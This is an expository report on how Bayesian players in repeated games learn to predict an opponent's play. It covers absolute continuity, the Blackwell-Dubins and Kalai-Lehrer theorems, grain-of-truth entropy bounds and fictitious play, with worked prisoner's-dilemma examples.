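# Learning to Predict the Path of Play in Repeated Games, and When It Leads to Nash Equilibrium

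## Repeated games, beliefs about an opponent, and what it means to predict play

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision round after round, and each sees what the others have done so far. A player who does not know her opponent's plan can hold beliefs about it and revise them as the game goes on. She *learns to predict the path of play* if the probabilities she assigns to the opponent's future actions approach the probabilities with which the opponent chooses them.

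Economists care about this property because it is one link in an explanation of Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no player could do better by changing plan alone. Rationality alone does not produce equilibrium, because players may all know one another to be rational and still expect different things of one another, as Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium*. Most economists have therefore come to think of equilibrium as the outcome of learning, imitation or evolution, according to Fudenberg and Levine (2016) in *Whither Game Theory?*. Their example is rush-hour traffic, where commuters find good routes by trial and error rather than by working out every other driver's reasoning. In the Bayesian version of this idea, beliefs lead to accurate forecasts, and accurate forecasts lead to equilibrium play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the central theorem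 for this version in 1993. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, set out the hope that players with suitably cautious beliefs would naturally reach equilibrium this way, and pointed to an obstacle. Both the hope and the obstacle depend on what "predict" means, and defining it precisely requires some formal machinery.

### The game and its repetition

The one-round game that the players repeat is the *stage game*. The example here is a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The payoffs come from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), which used them in simulations with language models. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

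| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −5 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the stage game's only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

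Now suppose the two players repeat this game forever under *perfect monitoring*, meaning that after each round both see exactly what both did. The record of all rounds so far is a *history*. A *strategy* is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next action for every possible history. "Always defect" is a strategy. Tit-for-tat is a strategy in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Grim trigger is a strategy in which a player cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects forever. A player who tosses a fair coin each round to choose between C and D also follows a strategy, which ignores the history.

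A strategy for just the first three rounds must specify an action after each of 21 possible histories (one before round 1, four before round 2, and sixteen before round 3), so there are 2²¹, or about two million, deterministic strategies. In an infinite game, the strategies form a continuum, so no player could check them one at a time.

The *path of play* is the infinite sequence of action pairs that the players produce. If player 1 uses strategy f₁ and player 2 uses f₂, the probability of any finite history is the product of the probabilities that f₁ and f₂ assign to the choices in it. These products determine the probability of every event about the infinite path, and so define the *true distribution*, written P below. For example, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 tosses the coin, each sequence of n actions by player 2 has probability 1/2ⁿ, and each infinite path has probability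 zero. But the event "player 2 cooperates in half of all rounds in the long run" has probability one.

Players weigh payoffs by when they arrive. With a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, player 1's payoff along a path is

(1 − δ) × [u₁(round 1) + δ u₁(round 2) + δ² u₁(round 3) + …],

where u₁ is her payoff in the stage game and the factor 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of a single round, so that cooperation for ever is worth exactly 3. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round. That is how experimenters bring an endless game into the laboratory: in an experimental paper that is also called *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel let each game go on after every round with probability 7/8.

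A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if neither player can raise the expected value of this sum by switching to another strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed. If two players both use the grim trigger, cooperating forever brings each of them 3. The best deviation is to defect at once, which brings 5 in the first round and 0 from then on, worth 5(1 − δ) in all. So the pair is an equilibrium when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.4. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by switching. At δ = 0.38, defecting at once is worth 3.1, so the grim-trigger pair is no longer an exact equilibrium but is still a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

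Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any discount factor. For patient players, the equilibria range from no cooperation to full cooperation. A player can therefore predict rather little about what will happen next from knowing that the opponent is rational, or even playing part of some equilibrium.

### Beliefs and forecasts

A *belief* in this setting is a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies. It is not directly a distribution over the opponent's next action; that follows from it. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is using one of several candidate strategies g₁, g₂, … and gives them prior weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to one. For any history h, let Lₖ(h) be the probability that a player using gₖ would have made all the choices player 2 made in h. Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights:

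wₖ(h) = wₖ Lₖ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ(h).

Player 1's own choices have dropped out. Their probabilities are the same whichever candidate is true, so they cancel. Her *one-step forecast* of action a is then the average of what the candidates imply, each counted with its posterior weight:

q(h)(a) = Σₖ wₖ(h) gₖ(h)(a).

If the belief is spread over a continuum of strategies, integrals replace the sums and nothing else changes.

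For example, suppose player 1 always cooperates and thinks player 2 is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to toss a fair coin each round. Before round 1, her forecast of cooperation is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. If player 2 cooperates, the weight on tit-for-tat rises to 2/3 and the forecast to 5/6. After five cooperative rounds, the weight is 32/33 and the forecast is about 0.985. Tit-for-tat never defects against a player who always cooperates, so a single defection by player 2 would permanently reduce its weight to zero and the forecast to 1/2.

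Player 1's belief and her own strategy together imply a probability for every event about the path of play. These probabilities make up her *predictive distribution*, Q. The subject of this report is how Q compares with P, the distribution that the true strategies imply.

### Any belief is equivalent to a single strategy

The forecast q(h) assigns probabilities to player 2's next action after each history h, so the prediction rule q is, by definition, a strategy for player 2. A player who is unsure which of many strategies player 2 is using therefore makes the same forecasts as one who is certain of a single, suitably blended strategy.

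This is a form of a theorem by Harold Kuhn, which Robert Aumann extended to infinite games, and the reason behind it is short. Write M(h) = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(h) for the probability that the belief as a whole gives to player 2's choices in h. Putting the posterior weights into the forecast shows that q(h)(a) equals M(h followed by a) divided by M(h). Multiply these ratios along a history and everything cancels except M at the end, because M is 1 before play starts. So certainty that player 2 uses the rule q gives every finite history the same probability as the original belief, whatever player 1 herself does. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls this single strategy a reduced form of the belief. (It is "a" reduced form because after histories that every candidate rules out, one can fill in anything.)

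In the small case above, the reduced form is an odd strategy that resembles neither candidate. A player following it cooperates with probability 3/4 in round 1 and, after mutual cooperation, with probability 5/6 in round 2. If player 1 defects in round 1 while player 2 cooperates, the probability that player 2 cooperates in round 2 is instead 1/6, because tit-for-tat would then retaliate. After any departure from tit-for-tat, the probability is 1/2 forever. The blended strategy appears to learn because Bayesian updating is built into how it depends on the history.

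Very different beliefs can have the same reduced form. In an example from Nachbar, one player is certain that the opponent tosses a fair coin every round. Another is certain that the opponent wrote down a fixed list of actions before the game, and regards all lists as equally likely. The second player is certain that nothing about the opponent is random, yet both players assign probability 1/2 to each action after every history, because earlier entries in the list reveal nothing about the next one.

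The equivalence also holds in the other direction, as Nachbar explains in his survey article *Belief Learning*. Any deterministic forecasting rule gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior belief. In Cournot's 1838 model, for example, each player expects the opponent to repeat the last action, as would a Bayesian who is certain that this is the opponent's strategy. Being Bayesian therefore puts almost no restriction on a player's forecasts. The restrictions that matter come from which strategies the belief covers. The equivalence doesn't extend to random forecasting rules, such as when a player occasionally discards the current rule and picks a new one, which amounts to abandoning the prior.

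### Fictitious play as Bayesian learning

The most studied forecasting rule is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The player keeps a count for each of the opponent's actions. Each count starts at some positive weight and goes up by one every time the opponent uses that action. The forecast probability of an action is its count divided by the sum of all the counts, and the player chooses a best reply to that forecast for the next round.

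On its face this is plain bookkeeping, but it is exactly what a Bayesian with a particular belief would do. Suppose player 1 is certain that player 2 cooperates with some fixed probability θ in every round, independently of the history, and that she regards every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After t rounds with c cooperations, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θᶜ(1 − θ)ᵗ⁻ᶜ, and its mean, which is the forecast, works out to

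(c + 1) / (t + 2).

This is fictitious play with an initial weight of one on each action. *Belief Learning* writes the same formula as a weighted average of an initial probability and the observed frequency, with weight t/(t + k) on the frequency. The uniform belief corresponds to an initial probability of 1/2 and k = 2. After six cooperations in eight rounds, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, which matches the 7/10 from the first form. Other initial weights correspond to other priors over θ, from the Beta family when there are two actions and the Dirichlet family when there are more.

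Against an opponent who cooperates with a fixed probability, the forecasts approach that probability, by the law of large numbers. But an opponent who is also using fictitious play may not act with a fixed probability. In the prisoner's dilemma this does no harm, because defecting is the best reply to any one-round forecast, so both players defect from the start and soon expect each other to. Fudenberg and Levine give a different game, due to Fudenberg and David Kreps, in which it does harm. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Both start with weight 1 on A and √2 on B. Each thinks B more likely and so plays A. The weights are then 2 and √2, so each thinks A more likely and plays B. Both then return to A, and they keep alternating forever. The players match in every round and earn nothing. Each sees the other play A half the time and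 ends up with a forecast close to 1/2, even though the other's next action is perfectly predictable.

Their long-run frequencies are right and their forecasts are useless. Any sensible definition of prediction has to count this as failure.

### How a learner can predict another learner

The example of the alternating players raises a general problem. If two players are learning about each other, each one's behaviour changes as they learn, partly in response to the other's, so there seems to be nothing stable for either to learn.

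A strategy in the repeated game is a rule for the whole game, and a description of how someone learns is such a rule. Suppose player 2 forecasts player 1's cooperation by the formula (c + 1)/(t + 2), with c now counting her cooperations, and cooperates with exactly that probability. If she always cooperates, he does so with probability 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. If she always defects, he cooperates with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. His behavior changes over time in a way that depends on hers, but the function from histories to probabilities stays the same. Kang points out that, in general, once an opponent's prior, way of updating and way of deciding are fixed at the outset, they define one mapping from histories to actions, and the other player's beliefs are about this mapping. Two such players can face each other without circularity, because each uses a function of the history, and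 the two functions together generate a path.

The fictitious players in the A-and-B game fail because each is certain that the other acts with the same probabilities in every round. That belief doesn't allow for an opponent who alternates, let alone one who keeps counts. In the words of Fudenberg and Levine, such players "have the wrong model of the world". The failure isn't due to a moving target, since the rule each player follows never changes. It is much harder to determine whether two players who both choose optimally can each have a belief that allows for how the other plays.

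The answer depends on the rule being fixed at the start. If player 2 were replaced halfway through, at a moment that the history does not determine, there would be no single ordinary strategy to learn about, unless the strategy also included the chance of replacement.

### What counts as accurate prediction

With f₂ for player 2's true strategy and q for player 1's forecast, Nachbar's definition for forecasts one round ahead has two parts. Player 1 learns to predict the path of play if

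- every finite history that has positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q; and
- for every margin η > 0, and for P-almost every path z, there is a round n(η, z) after which |f₂(h)(a) − q(h)(a)| < η for every action a, where h is the history that z has produced so far.

The first part keeps Bayes' rule usable, since a player who observes an event she thought impossible would have to divide by zero. It is much weaker than absolute continuity, which also applies to events about the infinite path. Kalai and Lehrer proved that forecasts become accurate under absolute continuity. The second part is the main requirement, that the forecasts eventually come within any given margin of the truth, however narrow, and stay there. The time this takes has no fixed limit and may differ from path to path. In the example where player 2 either plays tit-for-tat or tosses a coin, and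 player 1 always cooperates, her forecast comes within 0.01 of the truth after six rounds if he plays tit-for-tat. If he tosses the coin, her forecast becomes exactly right as soon as he first defects, which may be in round 1 or in round 20.

One can ask for more than the next round. Player 1 might want to know how likely it is that cooperation will last for the next hundred rounds, or that it will ever break down. Write P(E | h) and Q(E | h) for the true and the predicted probability of an event E about future play, given the history h. The most demanding definition is that for every η > 0 and P-almost every path there is a round after which

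|P(E | h) − Q(E | h)| ≤ η for all events E at once,

including those that depend on the infinitely distant future. This is *strong merging*. Accuracy for the next round is *weak merging*; it carries over to any fixed number of rounds ahead, but not to the whole future at once.

Much recent work uses a distance that covers the whole future and yet gives little weight to its remote parts. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, takes, for each k, the largest gap between the two distributions over events that the first k rounds settle, multiplies it by 2⁻ᵏ, and adds up:

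d(P, Q) = Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ × (largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over events A about the first k rounds).

After a player reaches history h, the same formula applies to play from h onwards. Disagreements that appear only after the tenth round add at most 1/1024 to the distance. Norman and Kang both say that a player learns to predict the path of play if this distance, measured from the current history, goes to zero along almost every path. Kang calls this definition "strong" and proves that it implies accurate predictions of the next round. It is still a form of weak merging, because two distributions can be close in this sense and disagree completely about the far future.

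In all of these definitions, "almost every path" means a set of paths that has probability one under P, the distribution the real strategies generate, rather than under player 1's beliefs. If she is certain that player 2 always defects, she expects her forecasts to be perfect, but if he actually tosses a coin, she fails the definition the first time he cooperates. Her forecasts may still fail on paths that have probability zero under P. Suppose player 2 tosses the coin and it comes up "cooperate" every time. A player 1 who was undecided between tit-for-tat and the coin would grow ever more sure of tit-for-tat, and her forecast probability of cooperation would approach 1 when the true probability is 1/2. This failure does not violate the definition, because the path has probability zero under P.

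A forecast is accurate if it is close to the probabilities that someone who knew the opponent's strategy would assign to the next action. Against the coin-tosser, a forecast of 1/2 is the best possible, though player 1 still never knows which action is coming. Against an opponent who follows a list written in advance, the same forecast is off by 1/2 in every round, because the true probability of the next action is always 0 or 1. The player who regards all lists as equally likely never gets any closer to that true probability.

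Finally, the definitions do not require player 1 to have correct beliefs about histories that the players never reach. P and Q both describe play under the strategy she actually uses, so comparing them does not test her beliefs about what would happen if she acted differently. Suppose she is certain that player 2 uses the grim trigger, when in fact he would cooperate whatever she did. With a discount factor above 0.4, her best reply to her belief is to cooperate forever. Both players then cooperate in every round, as she predicted, and P and Q agree exactly from the first round on. But she earns 3 a round when she could have earned 5 by always defecting.

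Fudenberg and Levine explain American monetary policy in the 1960s the same way. They argue that the Federal Reserve kept inflation high because it believed low inflation would cause high unemployment, and that while inflation stayed high, it saw no evidence that could have corrected this belief. They add that such errors may not last, because evidence about the untried action can eventually appear. That evidence comes from someone leaving the path of play, by accident or as an experiment, and accurate forecasts along the path give a player no reason to leave it.

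## Why forecasts become accurate under absolute continuity

A player who learns by Bayes' rule can shift weight among the possibilities she allowed for at the start, but she cannot add new ones. Her forecasts become accurate if those possibilities include what actually happens. The precise condition is *absolute continuity*, which requires that every event with positive probability under the true distribution P also have positive probability under her predictive distribution Q. The converse is not required, so she may also give positive probability to events that have probability zero under P.

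### An example with the grim trigger

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) illustrates the idea with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 thinks that player 2 is using one of the strategies g₀, g₁, g₂, … or g∞. The strategy g∞ is the grim trigger, while gₜ follows the grim trigger for the first t rounds and then defects forever. So g₀ is "always defect", and g₅ defects from round 6 on even if player 1 has always cooperated.

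Suppose player 1 gives prior weight 0.2 to the grim trigger and 0.8 × (1/2)ᵗ⁺¹ to each gₜ (0.4 to g₀, 0.2 to g₁, 0.1 to g₂ and so on), and that both players in fact use the grim trigger, so they cooperate in every round.

After n cooperative rounds, player 1 can rule out g₀ to gₙ₋₁, and the remaining candidates have a total prior weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)ⁿ. After five rounds this total is 0.225, so the posterior weight on the grim trigger is 0.2/0.225, or 0.889. Of the remaining candidates, only g₅ implies defection in round 6, and its weight has risen from 0.0125 to 0.056. She therefore forecasts cooperation in round 6 with probability 0.944.

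| Cooperative rounds so far | Posterior weight on the grim trigger | Forecast of cooperation in the next round | P(history) / Q(history) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 4.98 |

She never becomes certain, because infinitely many candidates with a later betrayal always survive. Their combined weight goes to zero all the same.

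If player 2 were using g₇ instead, player 1 would expect cooperation in round 8 with probability 0.985, but player 2 would defect. One bad forecast after a run of improving ones does not violate the definition of learning. After the defection, only g₇ would fit the history, and all of player 1's later forecasts would be exactly right.

### The two theorems

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962, with no game in mind. They asked whether two people with different prior opinions, watching the same stream of data, would come to agree about the future. If one of the two "opinions" is the truth, the question becomes whether the other person learns to predict. In the notation used here, their theorem is that if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then for P-almost every path

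dₙ = largest value of |P(E | hₙ) − Q(E | hₙ)| over all events E

goes to zero, where hₙ is the history after n rounds. This is strong merging.

Theorem 1 of Kalai and Lehrer is the version for repeated games. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then for every ε > 0 and P-almost every path, there is a round after which Q, updated on the history, stays ε-close to P.

Kalai and Lehrer call two distributions ε-close if, outside a set of paths that has probability below ε under both, the ratio of the probabilities they give to any event lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. An event outside this set with a true probability of one in a thousand must therefore get a forecast of about one in a thousand. As the gaps shrink, each kind of closeness implies the other, so the two theorems are equivalent.

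### The proof

The proof below follows QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with a modern treatment of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, with the symbols changed to fit the game. It compares the truth with the belief using a ratio and shows that the ratio converges.

When P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the Radon–Nikodym theorem supplies a function φ on infinite paths, the *density* of P with respect to Q. For every event E,

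P(E) = E_Q[φ × 1_E],

where E_Q is the average under Q and 1_E equals 1 on the paths in E and 0 elsewhere. Loosely, φ(z) is how many times likelier the path z really is than the player thinks. In the trigger example, unbroken cooperation has probability 1 under P and 0.2 under Q, so φ is 5 on that path and 0 on all others. Without absolute continuity there could be no such function, because an event to which Q gives probability zero contributes nothing to an average under Q.

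Now take E to be the event that play begins with the history hₙ, and divide both sides by Q(hₙ). The result is

φₙ = P(hₙ) / Q(hₙ) = E_Q[φ | hₙ].

So the ratio of the two probabilities of the observed history is the conditional expectation of φ given that history. The last column of the table lists these ratios for the trigger example, where they rise from 1 towards 5.

Paul Lévy's convergence theorem applies to any quantity with a finite average. If we condition on more and more information that determines the quantity in the limit, its conditional expectations converge to it with probability one. Here the full history determines the path, and the path determines φ, so the conditional expectations φₙ converge to φ on Q-almost every path. The exceptional paths have probability zero under Q, and therefore also under P by absolute continuity.

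The limit is also positive under the truth, since

P(φ = 0) = E_Q[φ × 1_{φ=0}] = 0.

Along P-almost every path, then, φₙ converges to a finite positive number, and φₙ₊₁/φₙ converges to 1. Player 1's own choices have the same probabilities under P and Q and cancel, which leaves

φₙ₊₁ / φₙ = f₂(hₙ)(a) / q(hₙ)(a),

where a is the action that player 2 takes in round n + 1. The true probability of his action and her forecast of it come to agree. If he has only two actions, this settles the matter for the next round, because the errors on the two actions are equal and opposite.

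For games with more actions, and for the distant future, the proof needs another step. By Bayes' rule, P(E | hₙ) = E_Q[φ × 1_E | hₙ] / φₙ. Subtracting Q(E | hₙ) gives

P(E | hₙ) − Q(E | hₙ) = E_Q[(φ − φₙ) × 1_E | hₙ] / φₙ.

The difference is largest when E consists of exactly those paths on which φ exceeds φₙ. Given hₙ, the average of φ − φₙ is zero, so its positive and negative parts have the same size, and each is half of the average absolute value. Therefore

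dₙ = E_Q[|φ − φₙ| | hₙ] / (2φₙ).

The formula can be checked against the table. After five cooperative rounds, φₙ is 4.44, while φ is 5 with probability 0.889 and 0 otherwise. The formula gives dₙ = 0.111, which is the probability that player 1 still assigns to a later betrayal, although none will occur.

The denominator has a positive limit, so it remains to show that the numerator goes to zero. This doesn't follow at once from φₙ → φ, because rare paths with enormous values of φ could keep the average up. To deal with them, choose a large number M and split φ into U, the smaller of φ and M, and the excess V = φ − U. Let Uₙ and Vₙ be the conditional expectations of U and V given hₙ. Since |φ − φₙ| is at most |U − Uₙ| + V + Vₙ, the numerator is at most

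E_Q[|U − Uₙ| | hₙ] + 2Vₙ.

For the part with U, let Wₘ be the largest value that |U − Uₖ| reaches from round m onwards. For n ≥ m, the conditional expectation of |U − Uₙ| is at most that of Wₘ. Since Wₘ cannot exceed M, Lévy's theorem implies that its conditional expectation converges to Wₘ as n grows, and Wₘ goes to zero as m grows. For the other part, Vₙ converges to V, so the numerator is at most 2V in the limit, where V is the amount by which φ exceeds M. But φ is finite on almost every path and M was arbitrary, so the limit is zero, which completes the proof.

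The theorem requires only that player 1 update by Bayes' rule and that her beliefs satisfy absolute continuity. It assumes nothing about payoffs, so player 2 may be optimizing, making mistakes, imitating his neighbor or trying to lose, and player 1 need not respond sensibly to her own forecasts. Kalai and Lehrer add expected-utility maximization later, to get from accurate forecasts to equilibrium. Whether players who do optimize can also satisfy absolute continuity is a separate and harder problem.

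The proof also allows forecasts to get worse for a time. In a QuantEcon example, an observer thinks five possible paths are equally likely, while their true probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The largest gap between her probabilities and the true ones is therefore 0.2 at the start. A first observation tells her only whether the path is one of the first two. If it is, she thinks those two are equally likely, though only the second is possible, and the largest gap rises to 0.5. Averaged over what she might observe, it rises to 0.233. It falls to zero when a second observation identifies the path.

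### Why strong merging fails without the condition

Suppose that absolute continuity fails, so that some event S has positive probability under P but probability zero under Q. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so Q(S | hₙ) = 0 after every history hₙ that player 1 thought possible. But Lévy's theorem, applied to the indicator of S, implies that P(S | hₙ) tends to 1 on almost every path in S, so the gap between the true probability of S and player 1's belief approaches 1, its largest possible value.

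Sorin (1999), in *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, credits the converse, that strong merging implies absolute continuity, to a 1994 paper by Kalai and Lehrer. Together with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, it makes absolute continuity equivalent to strong merging. Sorin points out that strong merging therefore does not depend on how information about the path arrives, provided that all of it eventually does. For example, a player who sees results in batches of ten rounds strongly merges with the truth if and only if a player who sees every round does. Weak merging does depend on how the information arrives.

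The event S can be one that nobody could observe in finite time. Suppose player 1 holds the belief behind fictitious play, with every fixed cooperation probability θ equally likely, and player 2 in fact cooperates with probability 0.65 in each round. Player 1 gives positive probability to every finite history. But the event that the long-run frequency of cooperation is exactly 0.65 has probability one under the truth and zero under her belief, because a continuous prior gives no weight to any single value of θ. So dₙ equals 1 after every history, even though her forecast for the next round converges to 0.65. QuantEcon makes the same point for a family of continuous priors, and adds that two players with different priors from this family merge with each other while neither merges with the truth.

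A player who considers only fixed values of θ must therefore give positive weight to the exact true value to satisfy absolute continuity. She does this automatically if she has a finite list of candidates that includes the true value.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, gave a different proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem and used it to question how relevant absolute continuity is. The coin example partly supports their doubts. The condition requires a player's initial beliefs to agree with the truth about what can happen over an infinite stretch of play, which the player cannot check in advance. It is also stronger than necessary for a player who only cares about the near future. Lehrer and Smorodinsky showed in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) that near-term forecasts can become accurate in many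 cases where absolute continuity fails.

### From a grain of truth to absolute continuity

The most obvious way to satisfy the condition is to give positive weight to the opponent's true strategy. If player 1's belief puts weight w on f₂, her predictive distribution has the form

Q = wP + (1 − w)P′,

where P′ is what the rest of her belief implies. Anything with positive probability under P then has positive probability under Q.

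The same formula can hold even if she never considered the true strategy. Kalai and Lehrer show this with a variant of the trigger example. Player 1 has the beliefs described above and uses the grim trigger, but player 2 plays tit-for-tat, to which she gives no weight. Neither player ever defects first, so they cooperate forever, as two grim-trigger players would. Her belief in the grim trigger gives this path probability 0.2, so Q contains P with weight 0.2. She is wrong about how he would respond to a defection, but she never defects, so the error doesn't affect her forecasts along the path.

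Absolute continuity is weaker still. Suppose player 2 chooses t at random before the game, with probability (1/2)ᵗ⁺¹, and then uses gₜ. This is the same as tossing a fair coin before every round and defecting forever from the first tails. Player 1 still uses the grim trigger, but now she gives weight (1/3)ᵗ⁺¹ to each gₜ and the remaining half to the grim trigger. The path on which he first defects after t cooperative rounds is (3/2)ᵗ⁺¹ times as likely as she thinks. That factor is 1.5 for t = 0 and about 58 for t = 9, and grows without limit. If Q contained P with positive weight w, the factor could never exceed 1/w. So her belief contains no grain of truth, not even about the distribution over paths. But absolute continuity holds, because only countably many paths can occur and she gives each of them positive probability.

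Absolute continuity means that the density φ exists, and a grain of truth of weight w means that φ never exceeds 1/w.

This last example also shows how little the theorem guarantees about forecasts before they become accurate. While cooperation lasts, the true probability of defection in the next round is always 1/2. Player 1's forecast of defection is 1/3 before the first round, 1/6 after one cooperative round and 1/15 after two. Her forecasts get worse with each cooperative round because she becomes more convinced that she is facing the grim trigger. They become accurate only because player 2 is sure to toss tails eventually, after which she knows exactly what he will do.

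Authors do not always distinguish these conditions. Kang, for example, uses "grain of truth" as another name for absolute continuity when applying the theorem to language-model agents. The difference affects how soon forecasts become accurate, but not whether they do.

### How many bad forecasts a grain of truth allows

A grain of truth of weight w bounds the total forecast error over the infinite game. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) present the argument in *Reputations in Repeated Games* and credit it to Olivier Gossner. They apply it to a firm whose customers think it may be of a type that always provides high effort. If the firm does always provide high effort, the customers can be surprised only a limited number of times, because each surprise raises the probability they assign to that type.

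The measure of error is *relative entropy*. For a history h it is

D(h) = Σₐ f₂(h)(a) × ln[f₂(h)(a) / q(h)(a)],

the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of player 2's action and player 1's forecast of it. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast is exactly right.

Because Q = wP + (1 − w)P′, we have Q(h) ≥ wP(h) for every history. So ln[P(h)/Q(h)] is at most ln(1/w), however long the history. But P(h)/Q(h) is the product of the one-round ratios f₂/q along the history, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each round. Averaged under P, the term for a round is the expected relative entropy of that round's forecast. Adding up gives

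E_P[D(h₀) + D(h₁) + D(h₂) + …] ≤ ln(1/w).

The player's total forecast error over the game has a fixed limit, which depends only on the weight the player's belief puts on the truth. As Mailath and Samuelson stress, the rest of the belief can be arbitrary.

Pinsker's inequality turns the budget into a bound on the expected number of rounds with inaccurate forecasts. If a forecast probability is off by η, the relative entropy in that round is at least 2η², so a round with an error above 0.1 uses at least 0.02 of the budget. With w = 1/8, the budget is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats (the unit of relative entropy with natural logarithms). The expected number of rounds with an error above 0.1 is therefore at most 2.08/0.02, or about 104. For errors above 0.3, it is at most 12.

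The limit depends on the prior weight only through its logarithm, so a player who gives the truth very little weight does not do much worse. With a weight of one in a million on the truth, the budget is 13.8 nats and the limit on rounds with an error above 0.1 is about 690. The error threshold matters much more. With w = 1/8, the limit for errors above 0.01 is about 10,400 rounds.

These are upper limits, and actual learning can be much faster. In the original trigger example, w = 0.2 and the budget is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, which allows about 80 rounds with an error above 0.1. The table implies only four. Player 1 still uses her whole budget, since the product of her forecasts of cooperation over all rounds is exactly 0.2. But Pinsker's inequality greatly underestimates how much of the budget each error uses when the opponent's behavior is deterministic. Forecasting 0.9 for something certain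 uses 0.105 nats, about five times the 0.02 that the inequality guarantees.

The entropy argument also gives a much smaller limit on the number of bad forecasts than earlier arguments did. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that, with probability at least 1 − ε, this number stays below a limit that depends only on w, ε and the size of the error, and Sorin gives a new proof. For w = 1/8, errors of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the constants in Sorin's proof give a limit of about 3.3 billion rounds. The entropy bound gives 2,080, because the expected number of bad forecasts is at most 104, so the probability of reaching 2,080 is at most 5%.

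### Why absolute continuity alone gives no rate

The budget is ln(1/w) because φ cannot exceed 1/w. Without a grain of truth, φ has no upper limit, and the total error may be infinite.

The chain of logarithms shows that the total expected error equals the relative entropy between the two distributions over whole paths. *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) uses this quantity, calculated for the first n rounds, to bound the average forecast error over those rounds without assuming a grain of truth. In the example with weights (1/2)ᵗ⁺¹ and (1/3)ᵗ⁺¹, the relative entropy is 2 ln(3/2), or 0.81 nats, so player 1's total expected error is finite there too, and small.

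It is not hard to construct a case where the budget is infinite. Let player 1 be certain that player 2 tosses a fair coin before every round and defects forever from the first tails. In fact, after t cooperative rounds, he begins to defect with probability 1/(t + 2): first 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The probability that cooperation survives n rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

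This goes to zero, so he is sure to defect eventually, and player 1 gave positive probability to every round in which he might start. Absolute continuity holds, and once he defects her forecasts are exactly right. Until then she keeps forecasting defection with probability 1/2. From the second round on, that forecast is off by more than 0.1 for as long as cooperation lasts. The expected number of such rounds is

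1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which is infinite. She makes finitely many bad forecasts with probability one, and yet no finite number limits how many to expect.

Sandroni and Smorodinsky (1999), in *The speed of rational learning*, proved that under absolute continuity near-term forecasts converge fast "with density one", meaning that the exceptional rounds make up a vanishing share of the total. They also proved a partial converse, that absolute continuity must hold if the errors of near-term forecasts shrink as fast as 1/t.

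When neither the true probabilities nor the forecasts depend on the history, a 1948 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani shows how fast the forecast errors must shrink for absolute continuity to hold. If all the probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, absolute continuity holds exactly when the squared errors have a finite sum. Errors of 0.3/t meet this condition, but errors of 0.3/√t shrink too slowly. With errors of 0.3/√t, the player's forecasts for the next round still become arbitrarily accurate, but dₙ stays at 1 for every n.

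Even when absolute continuity holds, forecasts of the whole future can also become accurate much more slowly than forecasts of the next round. QuantEcon simulated an observer of coin tosses whose prior for the probability of heads averaged 8/9, while the process that produced the coins gave them an average of 1/9. It compared the observer's forecasts with those of someone who knew that process but not the particular coin. After 500 tosses, the two forecasts for the next toss differed by only 0.014. But dₙ, the largest disagreement about any future event, still averaged 0.49 over 80 simulated coins, and it averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. It fell most slowly for coins that came up heads less than once in 250 tosses, because the observer had initially thought such coins extremely unlikely.

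## Learning from a finite menu of opponent models

Beliefs are easiest to compute with when they cover a finite menu of strategies. Player 1 lists K candidate strategies for player 2 and gives each a positive prior weight, with the weights adding up to one. If player 2's true strategy is on the list with weight w, her belief has a grain of truth. Absolute continuity then holds, so her forecasts become accurate, and her expected total forecast error is at most ln(1/w). With equal weights this limit is ln K, which grows slowly as the list gets longer. Going from ten candidates to a thousand raises it from 2.3 nats to 6.9.

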